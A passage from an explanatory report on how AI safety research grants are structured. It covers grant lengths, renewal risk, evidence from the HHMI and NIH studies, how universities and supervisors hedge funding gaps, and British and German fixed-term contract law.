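Schmidt Sciences used the same system for its call on trustworthy AI, with slightly more reassuring wording. *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says that future years of funding "are anticipated" if the project performs well. The later multi-agent FAQ says only that they "may be awarded" and that the decision can depend on other factors. The weaker wording may reflect more cautious drafting rather than a change in practice, but a finance office would have less reason to rely on the second FAQ.

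An annual review is still much safer than a new open competition, because the project already has a funder and an approved plan and doesn't have to compete with hundreds of new proposals. If a three-year project has a 95 percent chance of passing each of its two reviews, it has about a 90 percent chance of receiving all three years of money. Schmidt Sciences hasn't published how often projects pass, so a university can't easily tell how much riskier a three-year award is than three years of committed money.

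Both FAQs include a question about whether an award made up of conditional one-year gifts would allow only one-year contracts for PhD students and postdocs, since some universities require the full cost of a multi-year postdoc in advance. Schmidt Sciences replies that it can front-load the award, paying several years of money at the start, where a university has such a requirement, but it doesn't give a yes or no.

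Schmidt Sciences will consider front-loading as an exception if the university provides evidence that the requirement is genuine. The requirement can come from local law, and the February FAQ gives French law as an example. The money has to be for specific postdoctoral fellowships or "other critical scientific roles," and it is unclear from either FAQ whether a PhD student would count.

Universities with the strictest hiring rules therefore get the most secure funding. A French university that can't legally advertise a three-year post without three years of funding may get all of the money at the start. A university that can offer the same contract on one year of funding has no such claim, so it must either give the postdoc a one-year contract or risk having to fund the remaining two years itself. A department's own funding guarantee to its PhD students might not count as a requirement, since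 it is a promise to the student and not a legal condition for hiring.

Some funding for individual students is also committed one year at a time. Under the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, students apply each year for an extension, which depends on their research topic and the foundation's budget. The new round provides $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, but no tuition or living stipend. Another source must already be paying for the degree, so losing the fellowship would make a student's research harder but wouldn't threaten their place.

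A funder can also leave the later research open without making the student reapply. The University of Cambridge's *PhD Studentship in Monitoring and Increasing LLM Safety* (2026), which Coefficient Giving funds, covers fees and living costs. The advertisement sets out research projects for the first 18 months, or 38 percent of a four-year PhD. The student, the supervisor and Coefficient Giving will then decide together what to study next. Cambridge calls the studentship fully funded, but the advertisement doesn't give the length of the grant or specify who would pay if the three couldn't agree.

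## Why do funders keep grants short, and does grant length change the research?

Funders' calls usually state how long a project can last but don't explain why. People discussed the arguments in more detail on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, whose donors have supplied much of AI safety's money. Around August 2023, Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, asked there whether funders should support people for more years at a time. He wrote that even very capable individuals usually received about 12 months of funding, and that the largest organizations returned to Open Philanthropy for funding every two to four years.

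Carey suggested grants of two to five years for people and organizations with a good record. Grantees would spend less time writing applications and could plan further ahead, and grantmakers would spend less time reading applications. He thought the biggest benefit would be career security, which grantmakers might overlook because most of them have permanent jobs. Most replies supported him. The main dissent came from Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, an online platform for small grants.

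### Keeping money free for better people

Chen argued mainly that promising money to one person takes it from somebody else. If a funder commits $300,000 to a senior person for three years, it can't spend the second and third years' money on a newcomer who turns out to be better.

He also argued that job security lowers productivity, and gave government jobs, tenured professors and large technology companies as examples. S.E. Montgomery, a former grantee, replied that, according to a good deal of research, insecurity harms both productivity and health. Chen's examples don't settle the question, because large technology companies earn more per employee than most businesses, and tenured professors differ from other researchers in many ways besides security.

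The argument about choice depends on who applies, not on the claim about productivity. Montgomery pointed out that a funder offering only short grants never sees some of the best candidates, such as parents and people with large mortgages. Montgomery had moved away from grant-funded work largely because it was insecure.

Another commenter, Larks, questioned whether flexibility requires reapplication. An employee with a two-week notice period has about 50 weeks less legal protection than someone on a one-year contract, but many people prefer the first arrangement because the job continues unless somebody decides to end it. Chen was sympathetic, and had suggested monthly grants that recur by default.

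A university department may bear some of the cost of a funder's freedom to switch projects. If the funder drops a PhD student to back a better project, a department that has firmly guaranteed the student's funding has to replace the money.

Aaron Scher suggested that short grants also make it easier for people to switch to new work. Those who have to apply every year can propose something new with little more effort than continuing their current work, whereas a three-year grant encourages them to stick with it. He wasn't sure that more switching would be good, since people might chase whatever topic was fashionable. Carey agreed that one-year funding seemed fine for people early in their careers, who switch more often and need less security.

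That concession makes sense for independent researchers but not for PhD students. A new student is early in their career and may well want to change topic, but needs a longer commitment than anyone else in the group except the professor.

### What if AI does the research first?

The field may also change faster than a student can finish a degree. Open Philanthropy expected the research priorities in its 2025 call to shift over time. It also wanted to prepare for the chance that AI systems could automate most of today's knowledge work within a few years.

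AI companies have since set target dates for automating research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment under human supervision. OpenAI had just met, on schedule, an earlier goal of building an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

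A British student who started a four-year PhD in October 2026 will be 17 months into it in March 2028. An American student who applies this winter and enrolls in September 2027 will be only six months in, and at the median pace would graduate in 2033. A funder who expects OpenAI to hit its target could reasonably hesitate to promise money for the years after March 2028.

One reply is that a funder gets useful work even from a PhD that the student never completes, because computer science students usually publish several conference papers along the way and build the dissertation from them. This reply is weaker for American students, because early coursework leaves them less time for research.

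Human researchers may also remain useful after 2028. At OpenAI in September 2026, people still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue. Agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The company hopes an automated researcher can work on safety too, but says it can't assume safety will keep pace with capabilities. If safety falls behind, people who already understand the subject will be valuable, including students halfway through a PhD.

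Short timelines are a better argument against recruiting new PhD students than against giving them long grants. A funder who thinks only the next 18 months matter should pay postdocs and students who are already trained, because a two-year grant for a new student funds few months of skilled research before March 2028.

Most funders are less certain than that. In its call, Open Philanthropy also invited fundamental research on predicting how AI systems behave, while acknowledging that such work often takes years or even decades to yield usable techniques. A funder who thinks progress could be fast or slow has a reason to make both short and long grants.

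### Do funders have the money to promise?

A funder can only promise money that it has or confidently expects. Chen said in the exchange with Carey that most funders, including Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, received donations to spend over the following year, and that donors criticized them for holding on to money longer. According to James Herbert, the Centre for Effective Altruism briefly allowed two-year renewals of its community-building grants, then dropped them because its own funding was uncertain.

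The exchange took place less than a year after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency trading platform. A large philanthropic fund collapsed with it and could no longer pay grants it had promised. A multi-year grant depends on the funder still having the money in later years.

Budgets have since grown a lot. The table gives rough estimates of AI safety grantmaking, made in mid-2026. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors, so its figures include money that others give on its recommendation. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund organizes grants funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

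| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
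| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |

These add up to about $540 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. Both totals count some money twice, because funders give through one another, and the 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving leaves out grants it didn't publish. Longview's 2026 figure assumes that the second half of the year matches the first. Even so, these problems are too small to account for the whole increase.

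Two of the funders are new to AI safety grantmaking. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to spend on AI model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Lightcone Commons started in 2026 with money from Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and others, and plans four rounds of grants a year.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, could afford a few long commitments. Funding one hundred American PhD students at MIT's off-campus rate would cost $8.8 million a year, or about $50 million over the median PhD length of 5.7 years. Coefficient Giving could set aside the full amount with 5 percent of its expected 2026 spending. It gets most of its money from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, so it doesn't have to raise a new budget from small donors every year.

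By contrast, setting aside the full cost of just six such students would use the Long-Term Future Fund's entire budget of about $3 million a year. Chen's argument still holds for a fund of this size. It also applies to some extent to the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth depends on the value of one company, although a foundation can set cash aside when it makes a promise.

With growth on this scale, staff time may limit funders more than money does. Coefficient Giving has about 70 people working on AI safety, so $1 billion comes to roughly $14 million per person. Every renewal takes time they could spend on a new grant, so a funder with a rising budget has its own reason to make longer awards.

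### Trying out new grantees

Some applicants have no record for a funder to judge. Open Philanthropy wanted applications from people who had barely thought about its research areas, because it had seen many researchers switch into safety and do good work. A small first grant lets a funder find out who will do the same. *Grants Only Go So Far* argues that, in general, a small grant requires much less trust than a large one, and the grantee can use it to do work that earns the trust needed for more funding.

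A funder can also keep the application for such a grant short. Open Philanthropy asked for only 300 words at first, aimed to reply within two weeks, and hoped to decide within about two months.

This is a good reason for the first grant to be short, but it no longer applies once a group has done well. Carey said some people had never been refused a grant in years of applying, yet still had to apply every year. Their funders were testing them again despite already having good evidence of the result.

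A test also needs enough time to produce results. One commenter noted that slow decisions and badly timed deadlines force people to apply many months before their money runs out, so someone on a one-year grant needs results to show after about six months. Linch, a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, recalled that the fund's median response took about four weeks, while Michael Dickens said three to six months was typical of grantmakers in general.

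Departments already select their PhD students and monitor their progress. A funder that trusts the professor and the department could rely on these checks instead of judging the student again through a grant renewal.

### A break-even example

How these arguments balance depends on numbers that funders don't publish, but assumed ones can show which matter most. Suppose a funder supports 100 researchers at $100,000 a year. It can promise each of them four years at the start, or give them two years and ask them to apply for two more. Assume that:

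- A fifth of the projects are weak, so their last two years would produce nothing useful. The review catches three-quarters of them.
- Each application costs $10,000 in the time of applicants and reviewers, equivalent to about five weeks of a researcher's work.
- A tenth of the good researchers leave for something more secure or lose their funding by mistake. Each loss costs $100,000, the value of a year spent finding and training a replacement.

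The review stops 15 weak projects, which frees $3 million. Applications cost $1 million and losing eight good researchers costs $800,000, so the shorter awards produce a net gain of $1.2 million, or 3 percent of the $40 million the funder would have spent on four-year awards.

The result changes with the share of projects that are weak. The break-even share is:

break-even share = (application cost + p × cost of a loss) ÷ (q × money saved + p × cost of a loss)

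Here p is the share of good researchers lost and q is the share of weak projects that the review catches. With the numbers above, the break-even share of weak projects is ($10,000 + $10,000) ÷ ($150,000 + $10,000), or 12.5 percent. If more than one project in eight is weak, the shorter awards are better value.

| Share of good researchers lost | Break-even share of weak projects, if each loss costs $100,000 | Break-even share, if each loss costs $200,000 |
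|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 13% | 18% |
| 20% | 18% | 26% |
| 30% | 22% | 33% |

Whether a review is worthwhile depends more on how many good researchers leave than on the paperwork. If none leave, a review is worthwhile even when only 7 percent of projects are weak. If a fifth leave and each is expensive to replace, as a student halfway through a dissertation would be, more than a quarter of projects would have to be weak to justify the review. One-year awards would require three reviews in four years instead of one, so each researcher's applications would cost up to $30,000, and reviewers would have less research to assess each time.

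The example also treats the $3 million as a real saving. If the researchers who lose funding are PhD students with a firm guarantee, their departments may have to spend the same $3 million to keep them. The funder would still save the full amount, while applicants and universities would bear most of the costs. Short awards can therefore be cheaper for a funder even when they cost more overall.

Myers and Tham (2023) surveyed 4,175 American professors for *Money, Time, and Grant Design*. The professors reported spending 9 percent of their working time on raising money and 39 percent on research. But *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (Myers, 2022) found that scientists who spent more time on fundraising didn't do significantly less research, which is consistent with proposal writing having some scientific value. If an application costs $5,000 instead of $10,000, the break-even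 share in the main example falls from 12.5 to about 9 percent.

Evidence on how many people leave is harder to find. Von Hippel and von Hippel (2015) surveyed astronomers and psychologists and estimated that success rates below about 20 percent would drive at least half of active researchers away from federal funding. The Alignment Project's first round had a success rate of about 7.5 percent, well below that threshold. But a renewal should have better odds than a first application, and researchers who give up on one funder may find another.

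In the EA Forum thread, a commenter called porby described a shorter interruption. Porby had applied too late, was rejected and temporarily had to stop doing safety research. Porby wrote that a few months' warning would have been enough to prepare for the gap.

### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

The best-known evidence for longer awards comes from American biomedicine. Most academic biologists in the US depend on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government funder whose standard single-project grant is the R01. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private nonprofit, instead appoints a small number of scientists as "investigators" and supports their whole research program while they stay at their universities.

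*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009; published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2011) compares the two. It opens with Mario Capecchi, a geneticist whose 1980 application to the NIH contained three projects. Reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into the third project anyway, had strong results within four years and later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. He wrote that his funding would have ended abruptly if the results had taken longer than the grant.

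Azoulay and colleagues tested whether different funding encourages more gambles like this by following 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. They had no data on the people HHMI narrowly turned down, so their comparison group was 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. These prizes were small and ended after a few years, so the winners still needed NIH grants.

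Before appointment, the HHMI group averaged 17 papers among the most cited 5 percent, against 10 in the comparison group. The study therefore excluded scientists without a close enough match, which left 417, and gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled HHMI investigators in earlier hit papers, funding, career stage and other respects. It then compared how much each group's output changed after the HHMI appointments.

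Appointment as an HHMI investigator raised the total number of papers by an estimated 39 percent, the number in the most cited 5 percent by 55 percent, and the number in the most cited 1 percent by 97 percent. HHMI investigators also published about 35 percent more flops, papers that did worse than anything they had published before. Their topics were newer and overlapped less with their own earlier work. The increase in both hits and flops suggests that the scientists were taking bigger risks, and not only that HHMI had picked people who were about to succeed.

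The two groups' output was nearly the same for the first three years after appointment, and the HHMI investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. Some investigators told Azoulay and colleagues that they had started new lines of work immediately, while others had waited until HHMI first renewed them. A funder that judged a similar award after two or three years could wrongly conclude that it had made no difference.

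### Why length alone doesn't explain the result

HHMI awards differed from R01 grants in several ways at once. An HHMI appointment usually lasted five years and a typical R01 lasted three, but HHMI investigators also:

- faced a lenient first review,
- received two more years of money if HHMI didn't renew them,
- got detailed feedback from leading scientists,
- could change projects whenever they wanted,
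- had more money.

The study can't separate these effects. Per dollar, HHMI investigators published no more papers than NIH grantees. Azoulay and colleagues think the incentives explain most of the difference, but their theory predicts that scientists explore more when a funder tolerates early failure and rewards later success, which isn't mainly a matter of grant length. A five-year grant with a harsh review in the second year wouldn't meet those conditions.

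HHMI's reviews followed this pattern, ending 15.5 percent of appointments at the first review and 28.3 percent of the remainder at the second. The number of papers and hits a scientist had produced had no measurable effect on the first decision but did affect the second.

Unobserved differences between the groups could also explain the result. HHMI panels were looking for people who would do groundbreaking work, and they may have noticed signs that don't show up in publication records. The study rules out differences that stay constant over a career, such as a scientist's basic ability, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that panels spotted scientists who were about to try something new.

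The lengths have also changed since the 1990s. Nintil, a blog on science and its funding, points out that R01 grants now last about five years and HHMI appointments seven, so length doesn't seem to be the main difference between the two programs. *In Research, Time is as Important as Money*, an article on a Springer Nature website, reports that 80 percent of the 5,467 R01 grants the NIH made in 2015 were for four or five years. The NIH cut 31 percent of successful five-year applications to four years.

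The same article reports that a grant's length predicts its results at least as well as its size does. This might be because extra time helps, or because reviewers gave more years to the proposals they thought were best, which might have done well on shorter grants too.

### What professors would do with a longer grant

An experiment could avoid this problem by assigning grant lengths at random, but it would be very expensive with real money. Myers and Tham used imaginary grants instead. They asked each professor in their survey to imagine receiving a grant of $100,000 to $2 million that lasted two to ten years, with the amount and length chosen at random. The professors then picked the two most important changes the grant would let them make, from a list of five: taking more risk, working faster, moving in new directions, enlarging current projects, or making results more accurate.

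Longer grants made professors less concerned with speed. By the study's estimates, doubling a grant's length lowers the share who would choose to work faster by about 4 percentage points, from an average of 36 percent. Length had no clear effect on the other four choices across the whole sample.

Doubling the length of a grant increased willingness to take risks by about 7 percentage points more among tenured professors than among untenured ones. Extra time may matter less to assistant professors because their tenure deadline stays the same however long the grant lasts. Most HHMI investigators had tenure or were close to getting it, so the two studies' findings agree on this point.

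These effects are small for realistic changes in grant design. Making a grant 30 percent longer and 15 percent smaller would change a researcher's chance of choosing any given strategy by about one percentage point. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design probably matters more for who applies than for how the winners do their research. That supports Montgomery's point about the candidates short grants deter.

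In a second exercise, Myers and Tham asked how small a longer grant could be before the professor would prefer a shorter one. They modeled a grant's value to a professor as:

value = amount^0.77 × years^0.23

On average, professors would give up about $50,000 of a grant to make it a year longer, and they valued a 1 percent increase in a grant's money nearly four times as much as a 1 percent increase in its length. By this estimate, the average professor would value $500,000 over two years the same as about $360,000 over six.

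In the survey, an extra year only gave the professor more time to spend the same money, so the result doesn't show that longer awards aren't worth having. Such an extension costs a funder very little and is worth $50,000 to the recipient, but it doesn't pay for an extra year of a student's stipend. In practice, longer grants usually come with more money. Among more than 220,000 grants to large American universities, each extra year came with about $500,000 more in total.

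In 2015, one NIH institute tried a similar trade with a new award that was about 30 percent longer than usual but gave researchers 10 to 20 percent less money. Some researchers welcomed the stability, while others feared that labs would have to lay people off.

Only 3.3 percent of the professors whom Myers and Tham emailed completed the survey. Those who did were similar to the rest in their publications and grants, but they had nothing at stake in their answers. The survey also left out PhD students and postdocs, who have the most to lose when a grant ends. The professors already had guaranteed research money averaging about $430,000 over the next five years, and most had tenure, so a PhD student or postdoc would probably value an extra year more than they did.

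### From biomedicine to machine learning

The survey covered every major field, including 703 professors in engineering, mathematics and related subjects. How professors traded off money against time varied less by field than by factors such as how much money their research needed. Those whose work relied heavily on equipment and other purchases cared more about money. Machine learning researchers who need a lot of computing power may therefore prefer larger grants to longer ones.

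The HHMI results are harder to apply to machine learning, where a group can often test an idea in weeks and submit it to one of several big conferences a year. A biology lab may need years to set up new experiments and breed the animals for them. If longer awards help in machine learning, the benefits might appear before the fourth or fifth year. They might also be smaller, because researchers who can test a risky idea in weeks don't need a five-year award to try it. Long awards would still matter for theoretical work and for keeping a team together.

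HHMI investigators were also exceptional. About a third were later elected to the National Academy of Sciences, compared with 4 percent of the prizewinners. Azoulay and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to ordinary grant applicants, and that the quality of HHMI's feedback might fall if the program grew much. AI safety funders give much of their money to newcomers, whose results are harder to predict.

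The biggest difference may be the funding that a longer award would replace. The NIH grantees in the study typically had three years of money and could apply again to an established agency with regular deadlines. An AI safety group may have one year of money and no assurance that the same call will open again. Moving from one year to four could therefore help more than moving from three to five did, but neither study tested such a change.

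The two studies also don't show whether longer awards would improve the results AI safety funders want. Azoulay and colleagues measured success mainly by citations, and Myers and Tham asked about plans. A funder trying to prevent harm from AI would want to know whether the research made AI systems safer, and a widely cited paper doesn't necessarily do that.

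## How do universities and supervisors protect themselves?

When a grant is shorter than the job it pays for, someone bears the risk that no more money will come. A university or PI can place that risk on the department, the PI's other grants, the student or postdoc, or an outside employer, or they can avoid it by not hiring.

AI safety groups have published little about how they protect themselves. The documented cases are fixed-term postdoc contracts at King's College London and Oxford, a King's project that included an existing PhD student, and a nonprofit that hired staff to work with a research center at Berkeley. The other evidence below comes from universities in general. AI safety groups probably use the same methods, since they work under the same department rules as other groups, but it is unclear how often.

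### Teaching posts and department money

If a student's grant ends, American departments usually offer the student a teaching assistantship and pay the stipend from the teaching budget. The student keeps their place but may lose up to 20 hours a week of research time, which can delay the degree. The department has to fund an extra position unless it reassigns an existing one, which takes the job from the student who would otherwise have had it.

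A teaching job doesn't pay for a student's research. Marcelo Wood, who chairs the neurobiology department at UC Irvine, told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that paying students' salaries is very different from paying for their research, and that they can't progress toward a PhD without research money. In machine learning, the equivalent cost is computing. A safety student who loses a grant that paid for large experiments may have to switch to a cheaper topic even if the stipend continues.

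A department can estimate how many spare places it needs to hold in reserve. Suppose ten of its students depend on separate grants, each with an independent 70 percent chance of renewal. On average three students will lose their grants, but there is a 15 percent chance that five or more will. With five spare places, the department could keep everyone about 95 percent of the time. This calculation fails if the grants tend to end together, for example if one funder closes a program that supported half the students.

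### Pooling several grants

A PI with several grants can use one to cover a gap in another. If three students instead each depend on a different grant, and each grant has an independent 70 percent chance of renewal, there is a 34 percent chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) that all three keep their funding.

Now suppose the same three students have five grants behind them, and any grant can pay for any student. The students are all safe if the funders renew at least three of the five:

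chance of exactly 3 renewals + exactly 4 + all 5 = 31% + 36% + 17% = 84%

The drawback is that a PI with five grants hires three students instead of five. The table shows how this tradeoff changes with the number of grants.

| Interchangeable grants behind three students | Chance that all three keep their funding | Average number of students who lose it | Students hired per grant |
|---|---|---|---|
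| 3 | 34% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 65% | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 84% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 93% | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Pooling grants without spares doesn't improve on 34 percent, but it lets the PI choose who goes unfunded, so a student six months from finishing can get money that would have gone to someone who has just arrived.

The spare grants can still pay for computing, the PI's summer salary, or postdocs on contracts that end when the grant does. But if too few grants are renewed, the PI will cut these things to protect the students, so a postdoc in such a group bears some of the students' risk.

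The main difficulty is that many grants aren't interchangeable. For example, Open Philanthropy once recommended $1,126,160 for a computing cluster and a part-time administrator to serve a single AI safety center. A grant like that can't pay a student's stipend. If two of the PI's five grants carry similar restrictions, only three can support students, and the chance that all three students keep their funding falls back to 34 percent. A PI also can't freely use an Alignment Project grant to pay a student working on something else.

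The 84 percent also assumes that the renewals are independent. All five grants might instead come from one program that has a 20 percent chance of closing and, if it stays open, an 87.5 percent chance of renewing each grant. Each grant would still have a 70 percent chance of renewal overall, but the pool would cover all three students 79 percent of the time. If each student depended on a single grant from the program, all three would keep their funding 54 percent of the time. Pooling would therefore add 25 percentage points instead of 50. A PI is better protected by grants from different funders, though that means more applications and reports.

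### Hiring someone who needs less time

The PI can also spend the grant on people who don't need a new multi-year commitment, such as a postdoc or a PhD student already partway through. Paying the PI's own salary is safest for the university, which would employ the PI anyway.

These choices reduce the university's risk but give up some of what a funder may want. Paying existing students doesn't add new ones. A funder who pays for a professor's time gets more safety research only if the professor drops other work, such as teaching a course, or changes research topic. Hiring a postdoc adds a researcher, but someone must already have trained them, so if every group hired postdocs instead of students, the supply of postdocs would eventually shrink.

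A university can limit its exposure further by offering a postdoc one year at a time, even on a longer grant. The postdoc then carries nearly all the risk and may start looking for another job after six months. This is a particular problem in computer science, where companies compete for the same people. In 2025, 61 percent of new American computing PhDs whose jobs were known went into industry, according to a Computing Research Association survey. When a postdoc leaves early, the group also loses the months it takes to find a replacement, and a two-year grant may not leave enough time for a second search.

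### Conditional offers and money in advance

Some departments make admission offers conditional on funding. If the money doesn't arrive, the department can withdraw the offer or admit the student without support. The applicant bears this risk and often has no good way to reduce it. American applicants normally have to decide by April 15, so someone who accepts a conditional offer and loses it in May has already turned down the alternatives and may have to wait a year to apply again.

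Universities sometimes withdraw offers that applicants thought were firm. In early 2025, West Virginia University withdrew a student's place in a biomedical sciences PhD program. The university told Fortune (2025) that it was limiting admissions to its health sciences doctorates because of proposed cuts to federal research funding. Withdrawing an offer saves the university several years of costs, but applicants who hear about it may trust its later offers less.

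A university can require all of the funding for a post before advertising it. This protects the person hired from a failed renewal, but the funder risks having already paid in full for a project that turns out badly. Schmidt Sciences sometimes front-loads awards to meet such a rule.

The rule means that fewer posts exist. An Alabama postdoc costs about $107,000 a year by the earlier estimate, so a three-year post costs about $321,000. Under the rule, a PI with $250,000 couldn't advertise a three-year post but could advertise a two-year one. That would leave about $36,000, enough for some computing or travel.

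Some American universities now apply a version of this rule to PhD admissions. Miller and Smith report in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations* that these universities let departments admit new students only if the departments know they have enough federal or other funding. Enough funding might mean money for one year or for the whole degree. If it means the whole degree, a two-year grant wouldn't be enough to admit a student.

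### Legal limits on short contracts in Britain

British law limits how long an employer can keep somebody on a series of fixed-term contracts. Under *The Fixed-term Employees (Prevention of Less Favourable Treatment) Regulations 2002*, an employee becomes permanent after four years of continuous employment if:

- the employer has renewed the contract, or employed the person on an earlier fixed-term contract, and
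- the employer had no "objective grounds" for using a fixed term when it last renewed the contract or issued a new one.

UCU, the main union for British academics, explains in its commentary on the rules that the first contract can be any length. A single five-year contract doesn't break the limit, but renewing it would make the employee permanent unless the university could justify another fixed term. PhD students on ordinary British studentships aren't employees, so the regulations don't cover them.

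The important question for universities is whether a short grant counts as objective grounds for keeping someone on fixed-term contracts, and tribunals have answered it differently. In the Employment Tribunals case *Dr K Grisdale v The Chancellors Masters and Scholars*, an astrophysics postdoc asked for permanent status after working at Oxford since October 2017 on successive contracts, all funded by external grants. In February 2025 the tribunal ruled for Oxford because the money for his job had an end date and the university had no expectation of more. It accepted that successive contracts made it hard for him to plan financially, but did not examine whether Oxford could have organized its own finances differently.

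Andrew Ball, a zoology researcher at the University of Aberdeen, had won a similar case in 2008. He had worked there since 1999 on three contracts, and a government research council had funded the last two. The university argued that the grant justified a fixed term. The Employment Tribunals (Scotland) panel unanimously declared in its *Judgment of the Employment Tribunal* that the end date of his latest contract had no effect. Employment tribunal decisions don't bind other tribunals, so the Oxford ruling doesn't guarantee that another university will win.

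Even if a researcher has a permanent contract, the university can still make them redundant when the grant runs out. The contract doesn't end by itself, though. The university must give notice and follow a redundancy process, and it has more reason to look for other work for the person. University of Cambridge policy, for example, is to offer researchers as much security as short-term external funding allows.

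The four-year rule also does little for someone on one AI safety grant, because the postdoc jobs at King's and Oxford last about two years or less. A postdoc who got a second two-year contract at the same university would reach four years only as that contract ended, and one who moved to another university would normally start again from zero.

A change to unfair dismissal law on 1 January 2027 will affect these jobs more. Most British employees can now claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job, but from that date they will be able to do so after six months, according to the government's guide *Unfair dismissal rights*. The law treats the decision not to renew a fixed-term contract as a dismissal, so a university will need a fair reason and a fair process even when a one-year contract expires. The end of a grant can be a fair reason, but universities will no longer be able to avoid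 these requirements by using one-year contracts, which removes one of their advantages over two-year ones.

### Germany's academic contract law

Germany has a separate law for academic contracts, the Wissenschaftszeitvertragsgesetz. In most fields, it lets universities employ researchers on fixed-term contracts for up to six years before the PhD and up to six years after it, as long as the job helps them gain academic qualifications. It also allows fixed-term contracts when an outside grant pays for most of the job.

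On 12 November 2026, the Bundestag, Germany's lower house of parliament, passed a reform that sets minimum contract lengths for researchers (dpa-AFX, *Mindestlaufzeiten für Forscher-Verträge*, 2026). Under the bill the government introduced in August, a researcher's first qualification contract should last at least three years before the PhD and at least two years after it (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Befristungsrechts im Wissenschaftsbereich*, 2026). Some details may have changed, because the Bundestag voted on a version from its research committee (Hausding, *Reform des Befristungsrechts in der Wissenschaft*, 2026).

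The old rules still apply. Under the August bill, the new rules take effect on the first day of the sixth calendar month after official publication, May 2027 at the earliest. Contracts that universities sign before then stay under the old law.

The minimum lengths apply only to qualification contracts. Under the August bill, a contract for a job that depends mainly on a grant should match the period the funder approved. A German university with a two-year AI safety grant could still give a new PhD student a two-year contract. If it used a qualification contract instead, it would normally have to offer three years and find the third year's money itself. The government reports that universities are already using grant-based contracts more often, and the new minimums may give them another reason to use them.

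When the contract matches the grant, a university with two years of money shouldn't normally split the job into two one-year contracts. This protects researchers less if the funder approves each year separately, because the university could argue that the approved period is only a year.

The August bill also moves some risk from researchers to universities. The law already extends qualification contracts by the time somebody spends on parental leave. The bill gives the same right to people on grant-funded contracts, so a university may have to keep paying them after the grant has ended. The government expects this to cost state universities about €10.2 million a year.

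German university administrators argue that the law can't create permanent jobs without permanent funding. Their association says in a lobbying entry, *Anpassung WissZeitVG an Realität der Hochschulen* (Lobbyregister, 2026), that funding has shifted from permanent to project-based, leaving universities with fewer chances to create permanent posts.

### An employer outside the university

A research group can also have another organization hire its staff. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an AI safety group at the University of California, Berkeley, did this with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that gives free services to university groups working on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). Andrew Critch founded BERI in 2017, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

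Open Philanthropy supported the arrangement from the start, with $403,890 in July 2017 for BERI's own costs and its work with CHAI, as listed in Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. A later grant of $250,000 let BERI hire machine learning engineers for CHAI, either temporarily or permanently. Open Philanthropy then recommended $705,000 over two years, which included two years of support for CHAI but only one year for the machine learning researchers BERI had hired. Another grant provided $500,000 over two years for CHAI interns' stipends, software and computing.

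Because BERI hired the engineers, Berkeley didn't have to keep them on when a grant ended. The risk of a funding gap fell on BERI, and on the engineers if BERI had no other money. By July 2022, BERI had received more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy. Some of this was for general support, which BERI could in principle have used to cover a gap between grants. Open Philanthropy said it paid for engineers because CHAI could make more progress with their help, so protecting the university may have been a side effect.

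BERI can employ an engineer or pay an intern, but it can't replace a university's commitment to a PhD student or professor, because it can't award a degree or grant tenure. A second employer also needs funding for its own payroll and administration. In return, a group can get services that would be "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels," according to a description of an October 2023 grant reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. The grant gave BERI $70,000 to help more university groups in 2024.

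### Declining to hire

A PI who isn't confident about future funding can take no new students. The university then bears no risk, but applicants lose places and the research doesn't happen. Since early 2025, many American universities have done this on a large scale.

*US Universities Reduce PhD Admissions in Response to Federal Funding Cuts* (Gerhard) reports that the Trump administration froze reviews of federal grants in its first month, and that universities began to cut or freeze PhD admissions and hiring. Federal agencies also canceled grants they had already awarded. Harvard's graduate school rejected every PhD applicant on its waiting lists that spring, according to IBTimes UK. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) found that a geophysics department at the University of Pennsylvania had admitted two new PhD students instead of the usual three or four.

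Several organizations have since published broader figures. Miller and Smith report on 55 members of the Association of American Universities, a group of large research universities. The association employs both of them and lobbies for federal research funding. CRA tracks 63 computing departments and schools that answered its survey every year from 2020 to 2025. *Federal Funding and Visa Uncertainty Shape Fall 2026 Graduate Admissions* (Mulvey and Owens, 2026) covers physics. According to College Help Guide, MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth, described the university's cuts in May 2026.

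| Group | Measure | Change from the previous year |
|---|---|---|
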